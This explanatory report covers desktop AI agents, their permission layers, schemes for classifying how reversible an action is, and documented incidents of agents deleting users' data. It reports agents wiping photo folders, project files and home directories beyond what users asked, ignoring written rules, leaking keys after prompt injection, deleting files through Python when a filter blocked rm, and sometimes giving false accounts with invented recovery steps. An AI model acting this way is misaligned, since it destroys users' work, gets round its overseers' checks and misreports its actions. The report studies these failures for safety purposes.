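# Irreversible actions and unintended app access in AI agents that operate a user's desktop

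## What is a desktop agent, and what permissions does it need?

A desktop agent is an AI system that operates a person's computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, often with other tools as well. The user types a request, such as "put these receipts into the expenses program", and the agent opens the program, reads the window, clicks and types until it judges the job done. Because it works on the real machine, with the user's files and signed-in accounts, the user cannot undo everything it does, and permission to use one app does not confine the agent's effects to that app.

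Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a test version of a desktop agent in 2024, but Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls that it ran only inside a virtual computer, with a few applications such as LibreOffice and a limited browser. Anthropic announced on 23 March 2026 that Claude could operate users' own Macs, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Anthropic Unleashes Claude as Your Digital Co-Worker* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) dates the Windows version to 3 April. OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex the same ability, at first only on macOS, on 16 April, the date of Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reports the extension to Windows 11, which came at the end of May.

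Other desktop agents now exist. In April, MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* compared Codex on the Mac with Personal Computer, an agent Perplexity had just released. GitHub (2026) opened a public preview for its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows on 1 October. Google's version runs in the Gemini app for Mac and is available to paying adult subscribers in the United States. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* calls Google slightly late and counts Meta among the companies already offering something similar. Microsoft has been testing Copilot Actions, which has a rather different design, with volunteer Windows users since late 2025.

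Furze thinks the newest models have mostly solved computer use, though he bases this on a few simple tasks of his own. Anthropic still labels the feature a beta and warns that it may struggle with complex workflows.

### One cycle of observing and acting

A desktop agent consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model that captures the screen. The model receives a description of the screen and proposes an action, such as "click here", but it doesn't control the mouse directly. The harness applies the permission rules and either performs the action or blocks it.

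In the receipts example, the harness captures the current state of the expenses program and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model identifies what the window contains and chooses a next step, such as clicking "New expense". If the user has not yet approved the program, the harness stops and shows a prompt. Once the user agrees, the harness performs the click and captures the window again so that the model can check whether the form opened. The model then proposes typing the amount, and the cycle repeats. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex App Computer Use*, describes this sequence for Codex, and Sci-Tech Today describes much the same loop for Claude. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* promotes the feature for tasks that normally take dozens of clicks, so a single request may require dozens of passes through this loop.

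The description of the screen can take two forms, one of which is a screenshot. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shrinks every screenshot before the model sees it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, where a screenshot shrinks from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887, about a sixth as many pixels. If a label is then too small for the model to read, the user has to enlarge it in the app.

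The other form is the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the buttons, fields and text in a window, which macOS provides mainly so that screen readers can describe apps to blind users. MacStories explains that Codex reads this tree first and falls back on screenshots and simulated clicks at screen coordinates. The tree is awkward to work with and sometimes twenty levels deep, but it lets the agent find a control by its place in the window's structure rather than by its appearance. Reading the tree can also load the full contents of a window into the model's context.

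Neither form reliably shows whether a step is final. A button labelled "Submit" may save a draft or file a claim with the finance department, and the model has to infer which from context. The cycle also has the agent check the result only after it has acted. A new screenshot can show that the agent clicked the wrong button, which helps if the program has an undo command, but not if the click sent a message.

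Whether the user sees the click happen depends on the product. On Windows, Codex works in the foreground and moves the visible pointer (The Tech Outlook, *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*, 2026). On a Mac, Codex has its own cursor and can operate one window while the user writes in another. Claude also works in background windows on recent versions of macOS.

### Why agents try the screen last

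Clicking is only one way for an agent to complete a task. If the user wants a summary of the morning's messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent could open the Slack app and scroll through it as a person would, or open Slack's website in a browser. It could also use a connector, a structured link to the service through which the harness sends a defined request and receives the messages as data, without opening a window. For work on local files, the agent could also use shell commands, which are typed instructions that the operating system carries out directly.

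Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the manual for the programmers' side of its desktop program, lists the agent's tools in order of preference: connector, shell, browser, screen. Fetching Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, while operating the Slack app through the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. OpenAI's *Computer Use* likewise advises users to prefer a structured integration where the app has one. This leaves screen control for software the agent can't operate any other way, such as hardware control panels, an employer's internal tools, and old programs without a programming interface.

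The choice of route also affects safety. A connector request usually has a name, so a harness can treat "read messages" differently from "delete message". A click reaches the harness as a screen position or, at best, a labelled control, with no indication of what the click will do. The agent falls back on clicking when no better route exists, so its actions are hardest to police in those cases. Connectors also carry risk, because Claude can use them to send messages and create entries in other people's systems, and a message sent through a connector is no easier to take back than one sent by clicking.

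### Two layers of permission

On a Mac, the user must grant the agent's program two operating-system permissions before it can work on the screen. Accessibility lets it click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording lets it capture what is on the screen. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all ask for both.

These permissions are broad. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that an app given this access can also access contacts, calendar and other information, and advises users to grant it only to apps they know and trust. Apple's documentation for administrators says the permission lets specified apps control the Mac through its accessibility interfaces, and its list of privacy settings says it allows apps to run scripts and system commands. Screen recording has a similar switch, which the user turns on or off for each app, according to Apple's *Control access to screen and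 system audio recording on Mac*. This switch does not let the user choose which windows an app can record, so it cannot be used to show an agent a calendar but hide a bank account.

Some agents also control Mac programs with AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. Apple has a separate consent dialog for one app automating another, described in its *Allow apps to automate and control other apps*. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* reports that Codex also needs an authorisation plug-in to work while the Mac is locked. The two main permissions are enough for ordinary use, and according to heise online, they in principle let the Codex app do anything on the computer.

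The product adds a narrower control called an app approval. During a task, the harness prompts the user to decide whether the agent may use a named app. OpenAI explicitly distinguishes the macOS permissions, which let Codex see and operate apps, from the approvals, which determine which ones. GitHub, Anthropic and Google also let the user choose app by app, though their products differ in how long an approval lasts and how much control it gives the agent.

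macOS enforces the system grants. App approvals are also real restrictions, but the agent's maker imposes them on its own software, through the agent's harness. That harness runs inside a program to which the user has already given control of the machine. If a fault in the harness let a click through to an unapproved window, the Accessibility permission would still allow the click, so macOS would not block it.

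App approvals also cover only part of what the agent does. In Codex, file edits and shell commands follow their own approval settings, even while the agent is operating the screen. If a user refuses access to an app, the agent can't control that app's window, but it may still be able to reach the app's data through files or shell commands.

On Windows, Claude users don't have to grant system permissions before they see the app prompts. Anthropic's setup instructions for Windows end when the user turns the feature on. GitHub also mentions the two system permissions only for macOS.

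In Microsoft's Copilot Actions, by contrast, the apps that the agent operates run under a separate agent account rather than the user's own (Microsoft, *Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), this account has its own Windows session and, by default, access to the apps installed for all users of the machine. Its access to the user's personal folders is limited, but it can request read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview versions, Windows asks the user for consent, and the user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent.

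Here the operating system sets a boundary that the harness has to supply on the Mac. The boundary is loose, because those six folders hold most of what many people would mind losing, and an agent with write access can overwrite it.

### The missing sandbox

Engineers usually contain a program they do not fully trust by running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs or networks it can reach. A virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, is a strong form of sandbox. If an agent wrecks the files in a virtual machine that holds only copies, the person running it can discard the machine and start another. Anthropic's 2024 version worked in a sandbox, as did OpenAI's earlier agent Operator. According to Sci-Tech Today, Operator used a sandboxed browser on OpenAI's servers and could not reach local files or apps.

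Desktop agents give up that protection to be useful. Anthropic says "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications," so the agent works in the user's actual mail program, with their actual mail. OpenAI adds that websites may treat an agent's clicks in a signed-in browser as coming from the user's account. A virtual machine would contain any damage to local files, but an agent inside one could still send a real email if someone had signed it in to a real account.

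The same product may sandbox some of an agent's actions but not others. Codex's shell commands run under sandbox limits, but its screen actions do not, because it can click anything visible. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, gives this as the reason for the per-app prompt, which substitutes for a technical barrier. Changes made through desktop apps can also be harder to review. OpenAI cautions that they may not appear in Codex's review pane until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks the file.

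### Effects nobody can undo, effects nobody approved

An irreversible action is one whose effects the user cannot undo with the means available at the time, so a reversible action can become irreversible later. TechRadar reports that Gemini makes temporary copies of the files it touches and removes them when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours. Once the copies are gone, a bad edit that the user could have reversed may be permanent.

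App approval does little to prevent irreversible actions, because it covers the whole app rather than each action. A user who gives an agent full control of a mail program has allowed it to read, draft, send and delete messages, and only some of those actions can be undone. After approval, the remaining safeguards are the model's training, any further confirmation the product requires, and the user's own attention. Anthropic says it trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files, but says in the same passage that Claude may occasionally do them anyway.

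The other problem is indirect access, in which an action in an app the user has approved causes an effect in one the user has not. Programs on a desktop constantly open one another and share files, as when a link in an email opens the browser. Anthropic lets users put apps on a denied list, and Claude may not operate those apps even if it asks for permission. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude may still affect a denied app through what it does in an allowed one.

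## What makes an action impossible to undo?

Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, the available means of recovery, and the person who has to use them. Suppose a user asks a desktop agent to clear old drafts out of a folder, and the agent removes a contract the user still needs. Whether the user can get the contract back depends on how the agent removed it and which copies exist. If the user works for a company, its administrator may be able to recover the file even when the user cannot.

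In automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions towards a goal, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition leaves out who could carry out the sequence, whether they know of it, and how long it stays possible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded scale for agents that call tools. Actions with an exact inverse rank highest, followed by those whose inverse works only under some condition, those that a later action can make up for with some loss, and those that use something up or cause an effect outside the system. A sequence of undo steps scores no better than its weakest step. Kang and colleagues also caution that an undo sequence worked out in advance is a hypothesis and does not prove that recovery will succeed.

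### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

Restoration brings back the earlier state itself. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history the user can open or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever acted already has the right to write that state back, without another person's help.
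- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Undoing an action requires both a record of the earlier state and permission to restore it. If an agent submits a wrong figure to a payroll system that locks entries on submission, the system's log may well hold the old figure, but the employee doesn't have permission to restore it.

Compensation makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. If the agent books the wrong hotel and then cancels for a fee, the user still loses the fee. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if its cost has a known limit and the user accepts any remaining difference. The presence of a refund button doesn't mean that either condition is met. Compensation can also come too late. A user whose flight the agent cancelled may get the money back but still miss the wedding they were flying to.

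Once information is disclosed, the earlier state cannot be restored, and often the harm cannot be compensated for either. A recipient cannot unread a message, and a backup does not help because the sender has not lost any data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Their rules treat incidental notifications differently. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar program emails the guests, reversibility depends on whether the user can move the meeting back. They concede that the boundary between intended delivery and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. This boundary matters a good deal on a desktop, because shared calendars and documents often notify other people of ordinary edits.

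### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that the actor may restore, with no outside observer | Act, then notify the user |
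| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved earlier |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and the like | Never act without explicit authorisation |

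If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An action the classifier does not recognise counts as R4 by default. An operator can lower a file edit to R1 by having the system save the old file first, but the system must confirm that it has the copy before it makes the edit. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

The classes do not measure severity. A typo in a public comment is R4 but trivial, while deleting a well-backed-up database may be R1 and still stop a business for an afternoon.

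Waghmare and Sufi applied draft labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connectors. They put 333 tools in R0, most of which presumably only read data. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. These labels are judgements about what the tools could do, not measurements of how often agents cause irreversible effects. Still, if the labels are roughly right, few of the connector tools that change something make changes the user could exactly reverse.

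### One file, four outcomes

The contract from the opening example can end up in any of several classes, depending on what the agent did with it.

According to Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017), if the agent moves the contract to the Trash in Finder, the Mac's file manager, the file goes into a hidden folder and stays there until the user empties the Trash. Apple says the user can restore it by selecting it and choosing Put Back. A record exists, the user may restore it and no outsider was involved, so the action is R1. It stops being R1 if the file is deleted from the Trash. Finder has an optional setting that removes items after 30 days, and an agent that empties the Trash to finish tidying destroys the record. On Ubuntu, a Linux desktop system, pressing Shift+Delete skips the trash, and the user cannot undo it, according to Ubuntu's *Delete files and folders*.

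The agent might instead type rm, the standard command for removing files. "The command line has no such safety net," Scripting OS X warns. GNU (2026), the project that maintains the version of rm found on most Linux systems, adds that someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents. The deletion is therefore R4 for most users, but it may be closer to R3 for someone who can hire a specialist, who still might not recover the whole file. It is R1 if the user has a current backup and can restore from it. Even after the agent runs shred, a command designed to overwrite a file so that nobody can recover it, backups and mirrors may hold copies that shred cannot remove, according to GNU's *SHRED(1)* (2026).

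In a synced folder, the deletion spreads. A file deleted from OneDrive on one device disappears from the user's other devices too, but Microsoft keeps it in a recycle bin. How long the user has to notice depends on the service and the account:

- Microsoft keeps deleted OneDrive files for 30 days on personal accounts, though the oldest may go after three days if the bin is full. On work and school accounts the period is 93 days, unless an administrator has changed it.
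- Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* gives 30 days. It covers files deleted on any device with iCloud Drive turned on, so syncing may rescue even a file the agent removed with rm.
- Dropbox, another file-syncing service, allows 30, 180 or 365 days, depending on the plan.

When a file is shared, deleting it affects other people, and some of them may not be able to restore it. Microsoft says that deleting a shared OneDrive item deletes it for everyone. Dropbox lets people restore a shared file only if they have permission to edit it, so a deletion that is R1 for the contract's editor is R3 for a colleague with view-only access, who has to ask someone else to restore it. Team administrators may have recovery options that ordinary members lack, but Dropbox says its support staff can't recover a permanently deleted file. Even if the file is restored, some effects of the deletion may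 remain, such as a colleague having signed an older version of the contract because the current one was missing.

Finally, the agent might email the contract to a stranger. This action is R4 even though it leaves the original file undamaged in its folder. The recovery tools described above don't help here. The user can delete the message from the Sent folder and ask the stranger to delete their copy, but the stranger may refuse or may already have read it.

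### When an undo destroys newer work

Even when a record exists and the user has the right to restore it, the obvious way to do so can cause a second loss. Suppose the agent makes a bad edit to a shared report at ten o'clock, a colleague corrects a different paragraph at eleven, and at noon the user restores the copy from before ten. This removes the agent's edit, but it also removes the colleague's correction, which the older copy never contained.

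Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files that differed in character set and line endings. They compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The first always restored the whole saved file. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved original to identify the agent's changes and removed only those.

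All three methods restored the original when there had been no later edit. When someone had since edited a separate paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that person's work in all four cases. The cautious method left the file alone, which kept both the later work and the agent's edit, while the merge removed only the agent's edit. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge also stopped and left the decision to a person. In a fourth situation, the system could not save the original beforehand, so it treated the edit as R4 and withheld it. Across the 48 observations, each combination of method and situation gave the same result every time.

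The tests also found similar problems in Git, a version-control system, and SQLite, a small database. They covered six tools in 16 scenarios, with two text variants of each, and repeating them all gave the same results.

In Git, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back one step and leaves the files in place. This worked after an ordinary commit. If the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the history and the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's there, though the contributor's file remained on disk. When the researchers included a check for later commits, the system stopped before doing any harm.

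The data loss in the SQLite case is harder to notice. The agent creates a table, someone adds a row to it, and the undo procedure deletes the table along with the row. The database now looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would count the recovery as a success. Waghmare and Sufi argue that a recovery test should check separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work survives.

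The database's rollback command could not undo changes to existing rows, because the tool had already made them permanent by the time it returned. If the old values had been saved, a conditional update could restore them, skipping any row that someone had changed again in the meantime.

### Lost drafts in the browser

A desktop agent can also destroy work by closing a window. Waghmare and Sufi typed two synthetic drafts into test web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back in Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome), Firefox and Safari. The pages differed in how much of the draft they saved as the user typed. Reopening the closed tab had these results:

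| What the page saved | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, plain text box | Whole draft | Nothing |
| The draft, for the browser session only | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Every edit, on the computer | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Only the first edit, on the computer | Whole draft | First edit only |
| Nothing, rich-text editor | Nothing | Nothing |

Loading the page's address again restored the whole draft only if the page had saved every edit. In Chromium and Firefox, the saved edits also survived a browser restart with the same user profile, but restarting with a separate profile lost everything.

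The Safari differences may not come from Safari, because the researchers tested it through its normal desktop interface and ran the other two browsers without a visible window. The results do show that "close tab" doesn't belong to a single class. The draft label for closing a tab or the browser is R3, which is too severe for a page that saves every keystroke and may be too mild for an unsaved rich-text editor. An agent usually can't tell from the screen which kind of page is open.

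### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their recovery experiments are small. They used synthetic local files and pages, and chose scenarios to probe particular claims about undo, so the results cannot show how often recovery fails in ordinary use. Later edits always came after the agent had finished, so the experiments did not test simultaneous edits. No outsider could see the changes, so the experiments tested records and write access but not disclosure. The failures are more informative than the successes, because one failure is enough to show that a documented undo command doesn't always work.

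The labels rest on weaker evidence. The authors drafted the registry with AI assistance, and one of them, Sufi, did the only completed human review. He considered 150 tools and rated 148, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels on 75 of the 148, or 50.7 per cent. The authors don't present this as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement, and it could hardly be either, since there was only one reviewer and he saw AI suggestions.

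Most of the mismatches were in the three middle classes, where the review matched only 17 of 80 draft labels. At the two ends of the scale, it matched 58 of 68 (28 of 34 in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4). Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, one stayed there after the review and the rest moved to a more severe class. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have observed the change, the conditions that separate R1 from the other classes. The two sets of ratings are fairly consistent on what is harmless and what is final, but much less so on what a user could restore. A harness would need that last judgement before letting an agent act first and notify the user afterwards.

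### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a user changes their mind while the agent is working, and sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions (I) leave the outside world unchanged, reversible actions (R) have an exact inverse, compensable actions (K) have a follow-up that makes the result acceptable, and irreversible actions (X) have no such follow-up, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Formally, an action *a* is reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing.

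"Idempotent" is an odd name for the class of harmless actions, because in mathematics it means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. Creating and deleting a file is also an imperfect example of a reversible pair. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but creating a file can undo an earlier deletion only if someone kept the contents.

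The two taxonomies classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. A correction repairs nearly all the harm if the agent told guests the wrong time for a dinner, but none if it sent a contract to a stranger. R4 is the safer label for an agent that can't reliably tell these cases apart, though the agent will then ask the user about many harmless messages.

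From their classes Zhai and colleagues derive a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)

If an agent has eight tools, and six search or edit drafts, one sends invitations and one makes payments, its ratio is 0.75. When the user changes a request after the agent has acted on it, conflicting I actions carry no penalty, and conflicting R actions only have to be reversed. A conflicting K action carries a penalty that no planning can avoid, and a conflicting X action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. These results follow directly from the definitions. Even a more capable model cannot unsend an email, so the remedy has to be changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps.

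The ratio is a crude measure because it counts tools but ignores how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues state that when an agent takes *n* actions, at least (1 − ρ)*n* of them are expected to carry unavoidable costs. That holds if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but an agent that searches fifty times and pays once will take far fewer such actions than the formula predicts, and one that mostly sends messages will take more.

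Their experiments partly support the ratio. They ran agents through simulated tasks such as planning an event, and introduced a change that contradicted the first K action as soon as the agent had taken it. A language model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and another instance of it as the judge, their recovery method scored 3.70 when every tool was in I or R (a ratio of 1), and between 2.84 and 3.06 at ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An agent told of the change at the start also scored lower as the ratio fell, from 3.89 to 3.36. The gap between the two scores was 0.19 at a ratio of 1, 0.77 at 0.75, and 0.44 at 0.25. (Their text gives 0.87 for the last gap, which doesn't match their table.) So recovery was harder when there were any K or X tools, but it did not get steadily harder as their share grew.

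Screen control fits neither scheme well. Both start from named tools, but when a desktop agent works through the screen, the tool is often just "click", and counting that as one tool in one class makes the ratio meaningless. Waghmare and Sufi allow a tool's class to vary with its inputs, but a screen position doesn't give enough information to choose the class. If the harness knows nothing else, every click would fall in R4 under their rule of labelling a tool by its broadest effect, and the agent would have to ask the user before each one.

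## How have agents come to destroy users' data?

In most of the documented cases, an agent ran a shell command or script that deleted or overwrote more than the user wanted. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first systematic study of how coding agents misuse their access to files. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking. Coding agents work mainly through files and shell commands, but they run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, and two of them, Codex and Claude Code, later gained the ability to control the screen.

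### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports concerned Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and eleven other products, including Cursor, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

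Of the 290 reports, 158 were classed as incidents, in which harm had occurred, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers worked out the definitions by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports that lacked the relevant detail. Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44 per cent of these reports, often replacing real content with stubs or erasing it. They deleted files in 39 per cent and leaked secrets such as access keys in 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm extended outside the project the agent was working on, to system files (15 per cent), the user's other files (14 per cent) or secrets (13 per cent).

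Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the cases were unrecoverable: 23 per cent were total losses and 17 per cent were partial ones, such as work the user had not yet saved in Git. Of the rest, 31 per cent were easy to reverse and 29 per cent took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups.

Agents often did not alert users to the damage. Of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68 per cent said it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21 per cent said it apologised, and 11 per cent said it gave a false account, sometimes with invented recovery steps. A user who relies on the agent's own summary may therefore not learn of a deletion until the recovery period has ended.

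People post about disasters but seldom about sessions that went well, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail. Products with more users and a public issue tracker will also produce more reports, so Claude Code's 97 reports against Cursor's 37 don't show that it is more dangerous. Selective reporting probably inflates the share of unrecoverable losses too, because someone who gets a file back with one Git command has less reason to write about it.

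### Causes in the model and the harness

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. They found a fault in the model in 168 reports and a fault in the harness in 218. They traced 105 partly to users who approved actions blindly or had turned off the approval prompts. The counts overlap because one report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong goal | 76 | Deletes a folder instead of renaming it |
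| Model: wrong scope | 50 | Deletes a whole project when asked to delete only the files it created |
| Model: misused tool | 27 | Wipes a drive because of misplaced quotation marks in a command |
| Model: ignored instruction | 38 | Discards three days of work despite a written rule against the command |
| Model: lost instruction | 28 | Rewrites a project's history after the rule against it has dropped out of the session |
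| Model: prompt injection | 21 | Sends out access keys because a web page contained text telling it to |
| Harness: shell loophole | 77 | Blocks the agent's file reader but lets a shell command read the same file |
| Harness: filter blind to effects | 52 | Blocks rm but not a Python script that deletes files |
| Harness: ill-fitting sandbox | 41 | Stops legitimate tests, so the user turns the sandbox off |
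| Harness: rigid policy | 130 | Allows every change inside a project, including the loss of unsaved work |

The first three model faults are a wrong goal, a wrong scope and a misused tool. With a wrong goal, the model does something other than what the user asked. One user wanted Claude Code to reorganise folders and archive whatever did not fit a category, but it deleted years of teaching materials. With a wrong scope, the model understands the task but applies it too broadly. With a misused tool, the model has a sound plan but issues the wrong command. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On a Mac or Linux machine, the shell interprets that character as the home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings, unless the command marks it as a plain character. The agent's command did not do this, so it deleted the home directory.

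An instruction can fail because the model ignores it or because the model no longer has it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long session fills the context, the harness replaces older material with a summary. This step, called compaction, may drop a rule the user gave at the start. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the rule is no longer in the text the model receives. Failures can also begin with an attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a page, message or file, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction.

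The harness faults mostly come from rules that apply to particular tools or commands rather than to their effects. A harness can check each call to its own file tools because it carries out those calls itself. A shell command runs outside those tools, so their rules don't apply to it. Harness makers therefore add filters for dangerous commands, but these check only a command's text, not what it does. Codex at one point blocked rm even for users who had given it full access, and the agent deleted files through Python instead.

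A sandbox directly limits what an agent can affect, but it can block legitimate work and still leave valuable files inside it exposed. Several harnesses prompt the user to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, and after repeated prompts some users turn it off permanently. Fixed policies can also lead users to turn off protections. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

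In a few reports, the harness destroyed a file without any decision by the model. One Cursor user clicked "Reject" on some proposed changes, and Cursor deleted the source file, which the AI hadn't created.

The cause counts, 218 for harnesses and 168 for models, include the 83 weaknesses, so they don't show that harnesses cause more losses than models do. Some of those weaknesses are complaints that a harness asks for permission too often or that its sandbox won't start. Nobody lost a file in these cases, but they are evidence of bad controls, which push users towards working without any.

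### Fifteen years of photographs

The individual cases below show the order of events, which the counts leave out. In most of them, the user authorised something harmless and the agent did the damage while cleaning up. It meant to delete an empty folder, a test copy or a temporary directory, but its command destroyed the user's real data.

In February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. According to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. The agent then tried to rename something and deleted a folder with all the photographs his wife had taken on her camera over 15 years.

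Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explains that its script ran rm -rf on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. That command removes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The prompt Davidov had answered was about temporary files, and neither account mentions one for the folder. The standard command for removing an empty folder, rmdir, fails if the folder contains anything, so it would have returned an error message instead of deleting the files.

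Davidov first tried to recover the photographs himself and failed. They weren't in the Trash, because the agent had used a shell command. iCloud had already synced the new folder arrangement, his wife had no backup in Time Machine (the Mac's backup program), and disk recovery tools found nothing. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature he hadn't known about, which can restore files for 30 days after they are deleted, and he watched tens of thousands of files load. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records that Apple helped him recover the files. The whole account is Davidov's own, and the database words it as an allegation.

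Synced storage can also contribute to data loss. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Cowork destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents kept in iCloud. iCloud can store a file's contents online and leave only an empty placeholder on the Mac. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The copy would have looked complete in a list of filenames.

### A cleanup that followed links

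The highest reported number of lost files comes from a developer who described a September 2026 loss in a since-deleted Reddit post. He had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

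The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the computer. These led back to the live project. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the new script's safeguard against deleting linked folders protected only the junctions themselves. The script treated the live project's folders beneath them as ordinary contents of the mirror and deleted them.

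The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, about 7,332 from the old mirror and the other 48,218 from the live project. It also destroyed most of the project's Git data. Git's index survived and still listed thousands of filenames, but the stored contents and history were gone. The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly, so he had no remote copy. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows snapshots, but TechRadar reports no successful recovery. The account is based on the developer's own statements and his photograph of the screen.

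The agent was working on the copy, as the user had asked, but part of the copy was a link to the original files. Telling the agent to leave the live files alone could not have prevented this unless it also checked where each folder led. Zhong and colleagues' collection, which ended six months earlier, already included a similar case, in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing working copies of a project and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

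### Home directories deleted by mistake

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, lost data in August 2026 while building a safeguard against leftover files. His agents left clutter in /tmp, the shared folder for temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and clear it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the sequence:

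1. Fable proposed extra logic to avoid deleting files that a running agent still needed. Guillemot thought the result too complicated.
2. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's harness judged the work risky and switched to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8.
3. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise /tmp and the home directory as dangerous targets. It did.
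4. The test then cleaned up after itself. The cleanup step reused the variable that had held the dangerous target, so it deleted the home directory.

The check under test worked, but the test's own cleanup ran without it. Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the 700 GB directory, which included a week's work. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other traces. He appears to be the only source for these details.

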